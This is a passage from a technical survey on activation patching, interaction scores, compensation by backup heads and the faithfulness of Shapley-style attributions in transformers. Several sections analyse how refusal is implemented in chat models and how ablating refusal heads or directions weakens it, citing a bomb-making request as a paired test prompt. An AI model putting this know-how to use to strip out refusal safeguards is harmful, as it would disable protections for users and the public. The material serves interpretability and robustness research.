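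What a search finds also depends on how it proceeds. A greedy noising search tests connections in turn and leaves each one corrupted if corrupting it makes little difference. At an OR gate with two senders, it discards the first sender it tests and keeps the second, because the gate now depends on the second alone. The order of testing therefore determines which sender ends up in the circuit. Methods that estimate every effect from gradients in the clean run find neither sender, because they estimate each sender's effect with the other intact.

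To address this, Chen and colleagues test each connection with both noising and denoising, and select connections by the two effects combined. They label the gates by comparing a noising circuit with a denoising circuit of the same size. Connections found only by noising are labeled AND, those found only by denoising OR, and those found by both ADDER.

Chen and colleagues compared combined circuits with noising circuits in GPT-2 small, using three tasks, three search methods and circuits of 100 to 5,000 connections. Removing a combined circuit from the model did more damage than removing a noising circuit of the same size, which is expected if the noising circuit leaves working OR connections behind. The combined circuits also varied less between random seeds. With one method and 1,000 connections on the name task, two noising circuits differed in about 90 more connections than two combined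 circuits did. But when Chen and colleagues ran the circuits on their own, the combined ones generally did no better than the noising ones. Researchers dispute the value of this test, but Chen and colleagues concede that the result makes it hard to show directly that combined circuits are better.

The most persuasive support for the labels comes from the roles Wang and colleagues assigned to heads, which the procedure did not use. In the name task, OR gates almost always joined senders with the same role, while AND gates usually joined senders with different roles.

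Three kinds of gate don't cover every structure. In the model where any two of three components are enough, a greedy noising search that tests connections in the order A, B, C drops A and keeps B and C. A greedy denoising search in the same order does the same, so the rule labels B and C as an ADDER gate, although nothing in the model adds. The labels also depend on where each search stops. When the denoising circuit was much smaller than the noising one, the rule mislabeled many ADDER connections as AND.

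### Splitting a noising effect into two parts

A label also omits the sizes of the two effects. Vaidvanathan and colleagues keep both sizes and subtract one from the other. For a component $M$ and a pair of prompts, they need the score $Y$ from four runs. In the notation below, the first sign gives the state of everything that bypasses $M$ and the second gives the state of $M$ itself, with + for clean and − for corrupted. Later components recompute their outputs in every run.

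$$\text{noising effect} = Y_{++} - Y_{+-}$$

$$\text{denoising effect} = Y_{-+} - Y_{--}$$

The names for these quantities come from causal mediation analysis, which statisticians use to work out how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. The denoising effect is the pure indirect effect (PIE), since clean information enters the run only through $M$. The noising effect is the natural indirect effect (NIE). Subtracting gives the interaction:

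$$\text{INT} = \text{NIE} - \text{PIE} = Y_{++} - Y_{+-} - Y_{-+} + Y_{--}$$

So $\text{NIE} = \text{PIE} + \text{INT}$, where $\text{INT}$ is the pairwise interaction $I_v$ between $M$ and everything that bypasses it, treated as a single player. The interaction is negative when $M$ contributes less in a clean context, as in an OR structure, and positive when $M$ contributes more, as in an AND structure. Most published rankings of components use noising, so they include this interaction without reporting it separately.

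Patching one component at a time takes little compute. For the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B, noising takes 1,026 runs per prompt pair, including the two unpatched runs, and adding denoising brings the total to 2,050. Denoising requires the corrupted activation to come from a real prompt. Mean ablation inserts an average that no prompt produces, so it has no matching corrupted run to denoise.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs, each consisting of a sentence from the name task and a version with three unrelated names. Five of the heads show how much the two effects can differ ("L9H9" means head 9 in layer 9):

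| Head | Role | Pure effect (denoising) | Interaction | Noising effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| L9H6 | name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| L5H5 | induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 |
| L10H7 | negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 |

L9H9 has the largest pure effect of any head, but the interaction cancels almost all of it, and noising ranks the head 12th. L9H6 ranks 2nd by pure effect but 142nd by noising, so a study that used only noising would list L9H6 among the three heads that hurt task performance most.

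Denoising underestimates a different group of heads, the ones that help detect the repeated name. One of them, L5H5, ranks 2nd by noising but 19th by denoising. No name repeats in the corrupted run, so the rest of the model cannot use what L5H5 restores. All nine of the duplicate token, induction and previous token heads rank in the top 26 by noising, but eight of them drop out of the top 26 when the ranking uses the pure effect.

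These are averages, and the effects vary a lot across prompt pairs. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the standard deviation of the pure effect is larger than the absolute value of its mean.

### Why the choice of prompts matters

The size of the interaction depends on how far the activations move between the two prompts. Let $z'$ be the residual stream where $M$ writes to it, in the corrupted run. Going from the corrupted prompt to the clean one changes $M$'s output by $\delta_M$ and everything that bypasses it by $\delta_B$. Let $\Psi$ be the function by which the rest of the model turns the stream into a score, and define

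$$g(s,t) = \Psi(z' + s\,\delta_M + t\,\delta_B)$$

Setting $s$ and $t$ to 0 or 1 gives the four runs. The noising effect is $g(1,1) - g(0,1)$ and the denoising effect is $g(1,0) - g(0,0)$. Each is the integral over $s$ of the slope $\partial g/\partial s$, at $t = 1$ and $t = 0$ respectively. The difference between the two slopes is in turn an integral over $t$, so

$$\text{INT} = \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \frac{\partial^2 g}{\partial s\,\partial t}\,ds\,dt = \delta_M^\top \bar{H}\,\delta_B$$

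where $\bar{H}$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $\Psi$, averaged over the parallelogram between the four runs. It measures how curved the model's response is. This gives the bound

$$|\text{INT}| \le \|\delta_M\|\,\|\delta_B\|\,\max\|\nabla^2\Psi\|$$

with the maximum taken over the same parallelogram. The interaction disappears if the change of prompt doesn't affect $M$, or affects nothing else, or if the later layers respond in a straight line. Halving both changes cuts the bound to a quarter or less. The derivation needs a smooth score such as the log-odds. A yes/no refusal count jumps at its threshold, so the bound doesn't apply to it, although the four-run formula does.

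The measurements broadly agree with this. Vaidvanathan and colleagues computed the rank correlation between the heads' noising and denoising effects, which is 1 if both put the heads in the same order. In GPT-2 small, it was 0.996 for a grammar task in which the two prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. For the name task, it was 0.919 when the corrupted sentence swapped the two names and 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. The comparison between the two name-task results is the most informative, because only the corruption changed. The rankings agreed even less in larger models. The correlation fell to 0.15 for the name task in GPT-2 medium, and to 0.10 in GPT-2 XL for the Greater-Than task, in which the model completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year.

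The Greater-Than result is also a reason not to judge the distance between two prompts by how similar they look. The corrupted prompt differs from the original in just the year, 1501 instead of 1517, yet the correlation was only 0.513 even for GPT-2 small. The bound depends on how far the activations move, and changing one token can move them a long way.

An experimenter also cannot easily use such bounds to predict how large an interaction will be. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (Khemais, 2026) derived a related curvature limit from the weights of small transformers, and the limit was 650 to 2,400 times the largest curvature found by sampling. Khemais also found no rule that predicts the sign of an interaction between layers from the single effects. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model, Khemais ablated one head and one MLP on each of three versions of the name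 task. The joint effect differed from the sum of the single effects by 7, 12 and 33 percent of their combined size.

Components barely interact in some of the models that researchers use to check patching methods. Vaidvanathan and colleagues examined 129 transformers compiled from known programs and found essentially no interaction in 99 of them. A search method can pass a test on such models and still rank the heads of a trained model badly.

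### From single patches to joint removal

Researchers use single-component scores to choose sets of components, then remove the whole set. The damage from removing a set $C$ is the sum of the damage dividends of all its subsets. A single component's dividend is its noising effect, and Vaidvanathan and colleagues call the dividend of a larger subset $T$ its cross-interaction, $\text{xINT}(T)$. Separating the single components from the larger subsets gives

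$$d(C) = \sum_{M \in C} \text{NIE}(M) + \sum_{\substack{T \subseteq C \\ |T| \ge 2}} \text{xINT}(T)$$

and splitting each noising effect gives

$$d(C) = \sum_{M \in C} \text{PIE}(M) + \sum_{M \in C} \text{INT}(M) + \sum_{\substack{T \subseteq C \\ |T| \ge 2}} \text{xINT}(T)$$

For a pair, the cross-interaction is $d(AB) - d(A) - d(B)$, which is $I_d$ with corrupted activations as the replacement. Its sign is therefore opposite to that of INT, so redundancy makes it positive.

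| Components corrupted | Damage from each alone | Damage from both | Cross-interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| L8H6 and L5H5 (name task) | 1.214 and 1.082 | 1.793 | −0.503 |
| L8H6 and L10H7 (name task) | 1.214 and −1.249 | 0.595 | +0.630 |
| MLPs 1 and 2 (Greater-Than) | 0.374 and 0.517 | 1.107 | +0.216 |

L8H6 depends on information from L5H5, so corrupting both lowers performance by less than the sum of their separate effects. The two MLPs overlap in what they do, so corrupting both lowers performance by more than the sum. The middle pair, L8H6 and L10H7, also has a positive cross-interaction, but these heads aren't redundant. L10H7 pushes the model away from the right name, and it does so only about half as strongly when L8H6 is corrupted. A positive value suggests redundancy only if both components help on their own.

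A component's INT doesn't identify which other components it interacts with. The backup head L10H10 has an INT of −0.368, which suggests redundancy, but its noising effect hardly changes when the three name movers are corrupted. L10H2 has an INT of only −0.074, yet its noising effect rises from 0.05 to 0.31 under the same corruption. *Conditional Co-Ablation*, described earlier, measures changes of this kind to identify backups.

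Cross-interactions also explain the earlier result that removing all 144 heads did less damage (3.68) than removing the 26 circuit heads (4.75). The cross-interaction between the circuit and the other 118 heads is −2.52, which outweighs the damage from removing the 118 alone. The order was the same on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, so a few strange sentences can't explain it. Removing all the heads therefore doesn't set an upper limit on damage, and measured against that removal, the circuit would account for 129 percent of the effect.

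### Harmful and harmless prompts

Vaidvanathan and colleagues did not test refusal, so applying their work to it is an inference from the bound. Harmful and harmless prompts often differ in topic and wording, and they lead the model towards opposite kinds of answer. If the activations of a component and of everything around it both change a lot, the bound allows large interactions but doesn't guarantee them. Until someone measures both effects, a ranking of refusal heads by noising alone could differ from the denoising ranking as much as the two rankings differed in the name task.

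Studies of refusal do rank heads in one direction only. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) describes copying one head at a time from a run in which the model answers a harmful request into a run in which it refuses. That is noising, and heads that back one another up would score low. (The paper interprets a large effect as a return towards refusal, which is what denoising would test.)

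Early experiments on Llama-2-7b-chat suggest that the two directions of patching can give different results for refusal. Patching in six heads from a run on a harmful prompt was enough to produce a partial refusal, but the model could still refuse without those heads.

In *From Detection to Refusal*, Chu, Sun and Weng (2026) used pairs of prompts such as "Explain how to make a bomb using everyday items" and the same request with "model" in place of "bomb". They identified detection heads, which attend more to the harmful word, and refusal heads, which write along the refusal direction during the answer. When they set the detection heads' output to zero, the refusal heads contributed less.

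Like noising, this removal measures what the detection heads add while the rest of the model is working. If other components also pass information about harmfulness to the refusal heads, the removal will understate what the detection heads can do alone. Patching the detection heads' activations from the harmful prompt into the run on its harmless partner would test what they can do alone. The measured outcome was the refusal heads' activity, so a drop in it doesn't establish that the model stops refusing.

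Making the two prompts more alike reduces the interaction, but it can also hide components. When the corrupted sentence in the name task only swaps the names, one name still repeats, and noising leaves all four induction heads, including L5H5, out of the top 26. A refusal experiment that used two harmful requests on different subjects would have the same drawback, because a head that detects harm in general would respond to both, and patching it from one run to the other would change nothing.

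## Compensation and dormant backups

Two components can be redundant because both do the same work in the intact model, so the model still works if either is removed. They can also be redundant because one contributes little until the other is removed, then changes its output and takes over. Researchers refer to this change as compensation, or self-repair, and call a component that has no effect before the removal a dormant backup.

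Removing components can't distinguish a parallel model from a compensating one. Suppose heads A and B write along the refusal direction, and the refusal score equals the total they write, up to a maximum of 6. In a parallel model, each head always writes 6. In a compensating model, A writes 6 and B writes 0 while A is working, but B writes 6 once A is removed.

| Refusal score | Parallel | Compensating |
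|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 6 | 6 |
| A ablated | 6 | 6 |
| B ablated | 6 | 6 |
| A and B ablated | 0 | 0 |
| A ablated, B frozen at its intact output | 6 | 0 |

The last row is the freezing test. The experimenter saves B's output from a run of the intact model, then ablates A, runs the same prompt again and puts the saved output in place of B's new one. The repair that B carries is the refusal that disappears when B can't respond:

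$$\text{repair}(B \mid A) = v(A \text{ ablated}) - v(A \text{ ablated},\ B \text{ frozen})$$

This is 0 in the parallel model, because B still makes its usual contribution, and 6 in the compensating one.

### The Hydra effect

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that ablating a layer of Chinchilla 7B, a language model from Google DeepMind, usually lowered the logit of the model's top answer by less than the layer had contributed to it. The drop should be at least as large as the contribution, since ablation can also break whatever depends on that layer. The paper measured the contribution as the layer's direct effect, which is what its output adds to the logit with later layers and the final normalization held fixed. It measured the drop as the total effect, which is how far ablating the layer moves the logit when everything later can respond.

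"The Hydra Effect" used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced each layer's output with its output on other prompts. In the paper's examples, ablating one attention layer made a later attention layer contribute much more, while other attention layers barely changed. The effect is named after the mythical monster that grew new heads when it lost one.

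The MLPs responded differently. In the intact model, many late MLPs lower the logit of the top answer, and they lowered it less after the ablation. At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. The response was most regular at layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit to the ablated layer's direct effect explained 92 percent of the variance. By that depth, nearly all of the response came from weaker suppression by MLPs rather than from one attention layer taking over from another.

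Wang and colleagues found the backup heads in GPT-2 small and suspected that they resulted from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of the network. But compensation also occurs in this Chinchilla model, which DeepMind trained without dropout.

### Repair of single heads

Results from ablating whole layers on factual prompts might not generalize, so Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads on ordinary text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up for the other 0.3.

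Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed some repair. The repair was rarely complete on average, and it varied greatly between tokens for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the loss, so removing a head that had been helping raised the logit. For some heads, the direct effect didn't predict the result of ablation at all.

Part of this repair needs no response from any other head or MLP. The final normalization divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ proportional to its size. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller factor $S'$ and everything left in the stream counts for more. If nothing else changes, the logit moves by

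$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Take a token with a logit of 15, a head that contributes 0.5 of it, and a ratio $S/S'$ of 1.02. The logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2 percent change in scale hides more than half of the loss.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that when a head is ablated, normalization makes up for around 30 percent of its direct effect, averaged over many layers. They consider this estimate rough, partly because they had to cap each token's percentage between 0 and 100 to keep extreme values from dominating. The change in the residual stream's size also depends on the kind of ablation. For one head chosen to illustrate the effect, replacing its output with its output from another prompt shrank the stream on 91 percent of tokens, and replacing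 it with zeros shrank the stream on all of them.

A refusal score that subtracts one logit from another is less affected by this problem. Normalization multiplies the difference between the "Sorry" and "Sure" logits by the same ratio, so a 2 percent change in scale changes a log-odds of 6 by only 0.12. Apart from the effect of any fixed bias, this rescaling can weaken or strengthen a preference between two tokens but can't reverse it.

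They also traced some of the repair to individual MLP neurons. Suppose an early head adds 10 to a logit and a later neuron, responding to that head, subtracts 7. Removing the head removes both effects, so the logit falls by 3 instead of 10. In over 40 percent of the cases they examined in Llama-7B, the neuron that repaired the most made up for at least 10 percent of one head's direct effect. Different neurons did this on different prompts.

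The freezing test counts such a neuron as compensation, because holding it at −7 makes the logit fall by the full 10. But the neuron isn't a dormant backup, because removing it from the intact model raises the logit by 7, whereas removing a dormant backup leaves the logit unchanged. To tell which kind of compensation has occurred, an experimenter therefore needs to remove components individually as well as do the frozen run.

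### Searching for a dormant backup

Freezing tests a component that the experimenter already suspects. To find suspects, *Conditional Co-Ablation* measures each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen set of components. Let $z_M$ be the model's logits with the components in $M$ ablated, and $z_0$ its intact logits. For a removed set $S$ and a candidate $u$, the two effects are

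$$\delta z_u = z_0 - z_{\{u\}}, \qquad \delta z_{u|S} = z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}$$

and the score is the growth in their size:

$$\text{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(\delta z_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta z_u)$$

The size $\mathcal{E}$ is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's token probabilities and averaged over prompts. A shift that raises every logit equally doesn't affect $\mathcal{E}$, and wouldn't change the output. Computing $\mathcal{E}$ doesn't require a correct answer, so it measures any growing influence on the output, whether or not that influence is helpful.

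The paper proves that measuring components one at a time in the intact model can miss a backup entirely. The proof builds a small network whose logits are

$$z = z_{\text{base}} + [\,q + (1-q)\,a_b\,]\,w$$

Here $w$ is a fixed change to the logits, $a_b$ is the activation of a backup $b$, and $q$ is 1 while the main components work and 0 once they are gone. A second component, $n$, has the same activation as $b$ but doesn't appear in the formula. In the intact model $q = 1$, so the bracket equals 1 whatever $a_b$ is. Ablating either $b$ or $n$ changes nothing, and the gradients with respect to both activations are zero. Any score computed from a component's own activation, gradient and ablation effect is therefore the same for $b$ and $n$. When $q = 0$, the bracket equals $a_b$, so ablating $b$ removes all of $w$, while ablating $n$ still changes nothing.

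The change in a candidate's effect also has an exact meaning in terms of dividends. The effect of $u$ after removing $S$ is the joint damage of $S$ and $u$ minus the damage of $S$ alone. Expanding both into damage dividends, every set without $u$ appears twice and cancels. What remains are the sets made up of $u$ and some subset $R$ of $S$. The empty subset gives $\delta z_u$, so

$$\delta z_{u|S} - \delta z_u = \sum_{\varnothing \ne R \subseteq S} m_d(R \cup \{u\})$$

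One comparison thus adds up the interactions of every order between the candidate and the removed set. If any one of A, B and C is enough for refusal, C has no pairwise damage interaction with A or B, but the triple has a dividend of 1, which the comparison detects when A and B are removed together.

The terms can also cancel. If any two of the three components are enough for refusal, C's dividends with A and with B are +1 each and the triple's dividend is −2, so they sum to 0. Removing too large a set can therefore hide a backup. C becomes essential when only A is removed, but when A and B are both removed, the refusal has already failed and removing C changes nothing.

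### What the search found

The main test used the name task in GPT-2 small. The researchers removed the three name movers, ranked the other 141 heads, and checked whether the eight backups that Wang and colleagues documented were near the top. They measured this with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.941. The best attribution method that used only the intact model scored 0.665, and ranking heads by their effect after the removal, without subtracting their effect in the intact model, scored 0.758.

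To check that the result depended on which heads they removed, the researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads. They kept the 16 sets that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change to the output. Removing these sets gave an average AUC of about 0.40, slightly worse than guessing. Normalization didn't explain the result either, because the AUC rose to 0.983 when they held the normalization statistics at their intact values.

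The shortlist is fairly rough despite the high AUC, since only four of the eight documented backups made the top eight. The intact model also contains more clues than the comparison with 0.665 suggests. Ranking heads by how closely their activity tracked that of the name movers gave an AUC of 0.93, and ranking them by attention to the right name gave 0.96. The proof covers only a component's own activation, gradient and ablation effect, not these clues. Real backups also aren't perfectly dormant. In the intact model, the backup L10H6 gives 29 percent of its attention to the right name but adds only 0.07 to the margin. Its contribution rises to 0.21 when the name movers are removed.

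Removing the name movers took away 2.52 logits of direct support for the right name, but the margin fell by only 0.28 because the direct contributions of other components shifted to offset most of the loss. The eight backups increased their contribution by 1.11. The combined contribution of the other 133 heads rose by 1.17, from negative to positive, so the documented backups account for slightly less than half of the heads' direct response.

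Freezing then tested whether the selected heads carried the repair. With the name movers removed, the researchers froze eight heads at a time:

| Heads frozen | Further loss in margin | Documented backups among them |
|---|---|---|
| The documented backups | 0.57 | 8 |
| Top eight by conditional co-ablation | 0.90 | 4 |
| Top eight by shared activity with the name movers | 1.97 | 3 |
| Top eight by the best intact-state attribution method | 1.36 | 0 |
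| Top eight by effect after the removal | 0.03 | 1 |
| Random heads | 0.27 | 0.25 on average |

The loss of 0.90 means the selected heads change their output in a way that supports the margin. It doesn't mean the method picked the right heads, because freezing a set with none of the documented backups caused an even larger loss. Heads that suppress the right name may explain some of the larger losses, since freezing them keeps their suppression at full strength. The losses also varied widely across the random sets, with a standard deviation of 0.37.

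The researchers also tested whether adding the selected heads made the known circuit more complete. They kept only a circuit's heads working, removed the name movers and compared the fall in the margin with the fall in the full model. They call the difference incompleteness. It was 0.47 for the circuit without backups and 0.24 with the top eight heads added. Adding the heads with the largest effects after the removal lowered it further, to 0.18, although only one of them was a documented backup. A circuit can therefore approximate the model's response to damage while containing few of the heads known to produce it.

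The evidence is weaker outside this circuit. The researchers removed four kinds of heads, one kind at a time, using three forms of prompt for each. They then compared each remaining head's score with how much of the repair it carried, as measured by freezing. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged only 0.12. It was about 0.20 for name movers and for induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, and 0.03 for duplicate token heads. A high score is therefore a reason to run the freezing test on a head, but the score predicts the result too weakly to replace the test.

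They also tested eight larger or differently built models on repeated sequences. Removing four induction heads along with the ten top-scoring heads always did more damage than removing those four along with ten random heads. But in three of the models, removing the four along with the next ten induction heads did even more damage.

### Learned function or side effect

It is unclear why a model would compensate for losing an attention head, since no ordinary prompt removes one. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training occasionally breaks components, which would favour networks that tolerate the loss. Rushing and Nanda first assumed that the model had learned to repair itself, but became more cautious when they found the effect of normalization. Ablation can produce combinations of activations that no prompt would, and some repair may be an accident of how the model responds to them.

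Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, make the strongest case against a special repair mechanism. They asked four chat models whether statements were true and found one or two neurons in each model that carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. They then moved these neurons' activation in steps from its normal value ($\lambda = 1$) to its value on a matching statement with the opposite answer ($\lambda = -1$), rather than deleting the neurons. At each step they measured the contribution $E_r$ of a later component $r$.

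A backup that switches on when a signal disappears should stay flat and then jump. They found roughly straight lines instead:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those contributed more as the signal weakened. Lines fitted at $\lambda$ = 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the contributions at values halfway between, explaining 65 to 91 percent of the variance depending on the model. In the name task, seven of the ten heads the researchers could test followed the same pattern. They conclude that ablation reveals a link already active in the intact model. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, weakening the name movers by 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent increased the size of the backups' output by 3.8, 7.7, 11.4 and 15.0 percent, a nearly linear increase that fits this conclusion.

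A linear response rules out a switch but not a backup. In the compensating model at the start, B could write 6 minus whatever A writes. Its response would be perfectly linear and it would contribute nothing in the intact model, yet refusal would still depend on it after A was lost. A linear response also doesn't explain why training produced the link. In addition, Ahmad and colleagues tested mainly one task, using components whose weights had an obvious connection with truth or falsity.

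Compensation also occurs when heads are degraded rather than deleted. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) rounded the weights of ten name-retrieving heads in Pythia-410M to 4-bit precision, using deliberately poor settings. The heads kept working, but their direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, while the margin fell by only 0.54. This is some evidence that compensation isn't just an artifact of replacing outputs with zeros, although badly rounded weights, like zeroed outputs, weren't present during training.

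They also used freezing to separate the effect of the backups from that of heads that suppress the favoured name. After ablations that removed about 0.8 logits of direct contribution, the 410-million-parameter model's margin ended 0.07 above normal. It fell 0.08 below normal with the backups frozen, and 0.73 below with the suppressing heads frozen as well. Most of the repair in this model therefore came from these heads suppressing the name less. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the margin fell by 0.58 with every head free to respond, by 0.88 with the backups frozen and by 1.02 with both groups frozen. The backups contributed more to the repair in this larger model, but the total repair was much smaller.

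Freezing can itself cause harm, so the size of a freezing loss doesn't measure repair alone. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, freezing both groups led to a loss of 1.77, twice the 0.89 that the ablated heads had contributed directly. A frozen output matches the intact model and can disrupt later components once the rest of the stream has changed.

Suppression that weakens after an ablation may be part of a correction the model learned for ordinary text. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that neighbouring layers partly reverse each other's contributions in five of seven model families, without any ablation. The pattern was absent early in the training of OLMo 7B and had begun to appear about a fifth of the way through. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction. Such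 a model will correct less when an experimenter removes what it was correcting. But the pattern was not found in GPT-2, where backup heads were first documented, so this learned correction can't explain every case.

Rushing and Nanda suggest that compensation can also arise because many layers can each improve a running guess at the next token. If an early head doesn't make an improvement, the information that would have triggered it stays in the residual stream, and a later head can make the improvement instead. They support this by showing that the backups began moving names when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. They also point to evidence against it, since induction heads and previous token heads didn't seem to be repaired.

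Most of the measured repair seems to be a by-product of links that already operate in the intact model, and there is little evidence that training produced those links to survive the loss of a component. Refusal could be different, because developers can train it to survive such a loss. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes removing every refusal direction found so far during training, which forces the model to develop another. The DeepRefusal method in *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) removes the refusal direction at random during training. Either method could produce parallel mechanisms or dormant ones, since either kind would keep the model refusing.

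The tests of conditional co-ablation used names and repeated sequences, and the other freezing experiments here used the name task, so none of them measured refusal. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) cites self-repair as one reason ablating heads has a limited effect on the safety of reasoning models, but it relies on Rushing and Nanda's work for this. When Llama-2-7b-chat kept refusing without its six strongest heads, other components may already have been adding enough to the refusal direction, or they may have added more once those heads were gone. Freezing the other components at their outputs in the intact model while ablating the six heads would help distinguish these explanations.

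## What it takes for an interaction score to be faithful

The parallel and compensating models in the previous section have the same refusal score for every coalition. They therefore have the same dividends, Shapley values and interaction indices, although only one of them has a dormant backup. A score can be exactly right about what happens when components go missing and still leave open how the model works. Researchers use the word "faithful" for both kinds of success, and for two others:

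- The scores add back up to $v(S)$ for every coalition, as Harsanyi dividends do.
- A limited number of terms fits $v$ as closely as possible. Faith-Shap does this under its own weighting of the coalitions.
- A circuit behaves like the whole model when everything outside it is ablated.
- The explanation describes what the model really computes.

An experimenter who knows $v$ can check the first three meanings. The circuit test uses only two values of $v$, $v(C)$ for the circuit $C$ and $v(N)$ for the intact model, so it is easy to pass. For example, if any one of three components is enough for refusal, each one alone passes perfectly as a circuit, even though it omits the other two. Checking the fourth meaning requires evidence from outside the table, such as the freezing test.

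### From exact dividends to concepts

Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University has made the most ambitious attempt to get from the first meaning to the fourth, usually with words or other parts of an input as players. The argument, which Ren and colleagues began in their 2021 paper on sparse concepts, has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A network's dividends reproduce its output for every way of masking the input.
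2. No other set of AND terms does this.
3. Only a few of the dividends are large.
4. The same large dividends recur on different inputs of the same category.
5. The large dividends are therefore the concepts that the network uses.

The first two premises hold for any table of scores, so they provide no evidence about the network. They also give no reason to prefer AND terms over other kinds, because the Fourier expansion described earlier reproduces the same table with parity terms, and its coefficients are just as unique. For example, if a score is +1 when an odd number of ten inputs is present and −1 otherwise, the parity expansion has only one nonzero term, while all 1,024 dividends are nonzero and the largest has a magnitude of 1,024. The argument therefore depends on sparsity and on transfer between inputs.

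Ren and colleagues derive sparsity from three conditions in a 2023 paper. Let $\bar u(m)$ be the average of $v(S) - v(\varnothing)$ over all coalitions $S$ with $m$ members.

- Sets with more than $M$ members have no dividend, where $M$ is less than $n$.
- $\bar u(m)$ never falls as $m$ grows.
- $\bar u(m)$ doesn't rise too steeply: for some positive $p$, $\bar u(m') \ge (m'/m)^p\, \bar u(m)$ whenever $m' \le m$.

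These imply a limit on the number of large dividends of each size. The limit grows roughly as $n^{p+\delta}$ and is looser when positive and negative dividends nearly cancel.

They tested three language models of up to 7 billion parameters on 1,000 sentences, with ten words of each sentence as players. On average, about 30 to 50 of a sentence's 1,024 possible dividends were at least 5 percent the size of the largest, compared with a theoretical limit of about 180 to 290. The second condition held for 85 to 90 percent of the sentences, depending on the model, and the other sentences also had few large dividends.

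The observed sparsity is good evidence about words, but the proof explains less of it than it seems to. Ren and colleagues set $M$ to 9 in this test, which rules out only the dividend of all ten words together. Suppose there are ten components, where any one of the first nine is enough for refusal and the tenth does nothing. If the intact model scores 1, $\bar u$ is 0.9 for one component and 1 for two or more, so all three conditions hold with $M = 9$ and $p = 0.2$. Yet 511 dividends are as large as the whole refusal score. The theorem still holds because the conditions don't keep $\delta$ small, and here $p + \delta$ has to be more than 2. A smaller $M$ would exclude this example, but $M = 3$ would leave only 175 possible dividends for non-empty sets, so most of the sparsity would be built into the first condition.

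As evidence of transfer, Ren and colleagues cite Li and Zhang, who found that large dividends overlapped between inputs of the same category. They also argue by contradiction that without transfer, the network would contain an absurdly large number of patterns. But a network could have few large dividends on each input and different ones on the next. Thirty new patterns for each of 1,000 sentences would make 30,000, which is not absurd for a model with billions of weights, so transfer has to be measured.

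Faithfulness across prompts is easier to measure for components than for words, because an attention head is the same head on every prompt, while the fifth word changes. An experimenter could estimate the large dividends on one set of harmful prompts and use them to predict the scores of coalitions on another set. Accurate predictions would show that the dividends describe something stable about the model, but they wouldn't distinguish a parallel backup from a dormant one.

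### OR terms as a reply

Ren and colleagues accept that an OR relationship among many players breaks up into a large number of dividends. Their reply is that such a relationship is really one concept, and that the rest of the output will probably be sparse once it has been taken out. In the notation used here, the OR term for a non-empty set $S$ is

$$m_{\text{or}}(S) = -\sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(N \setminus T)$$

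If we substitute $v(N \setminus T) = v(N) - d(T)$, the $v(N)$ terms cancel, leaving $m_d(S)$, the damage dividend from earlier. We therefore need just one OR term to describe ten interchangeable backups.

Allowing both AND and OR terms makes the explanation shorter, but the second premise no longer holds, because the scores no longer determine the terms. The researcher must first divide $v$ into a part explained by AND terms and a part explained by OR terms, and every such division reproduces $v$ exactly. If the researcher picks the division with the fewest large terms, some of the sparsity comes from that choice.

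Chen, Cheng and colleagues applied OR terms to the internal activations of four image generators in *Disentangling Primitive Representation Structures for Image Generation* (2024). Their players were nine patches of a picture. For each set of patches, they searched for the smallest change to an internal layer that would let the network draw those patches, then split these changes into OR terms. Each term is a piece of internal activity that the network needs if it has to draw at least one patch in a certain region.

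The pieces added up to the measured changes with an error of 0.3 to 0.5 percent. The formula guarantees this match, so the small error mainly confirms the arithmetic. Chen and colleagues also report that each piece adds the same pattern to the picture whatever other pieces are present, which is a better test because it could have failed. A comparable test for refusal would add or remove a proposed piece of the mechanism in many internal states and check whether its effect stayed the same.

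### Objections to Shapley values

The best-known objections to Shapley values concern input features, such as a loan applicant's age and income. Not all of these objections apply equally to a model's components, because experimenters can set components directly.

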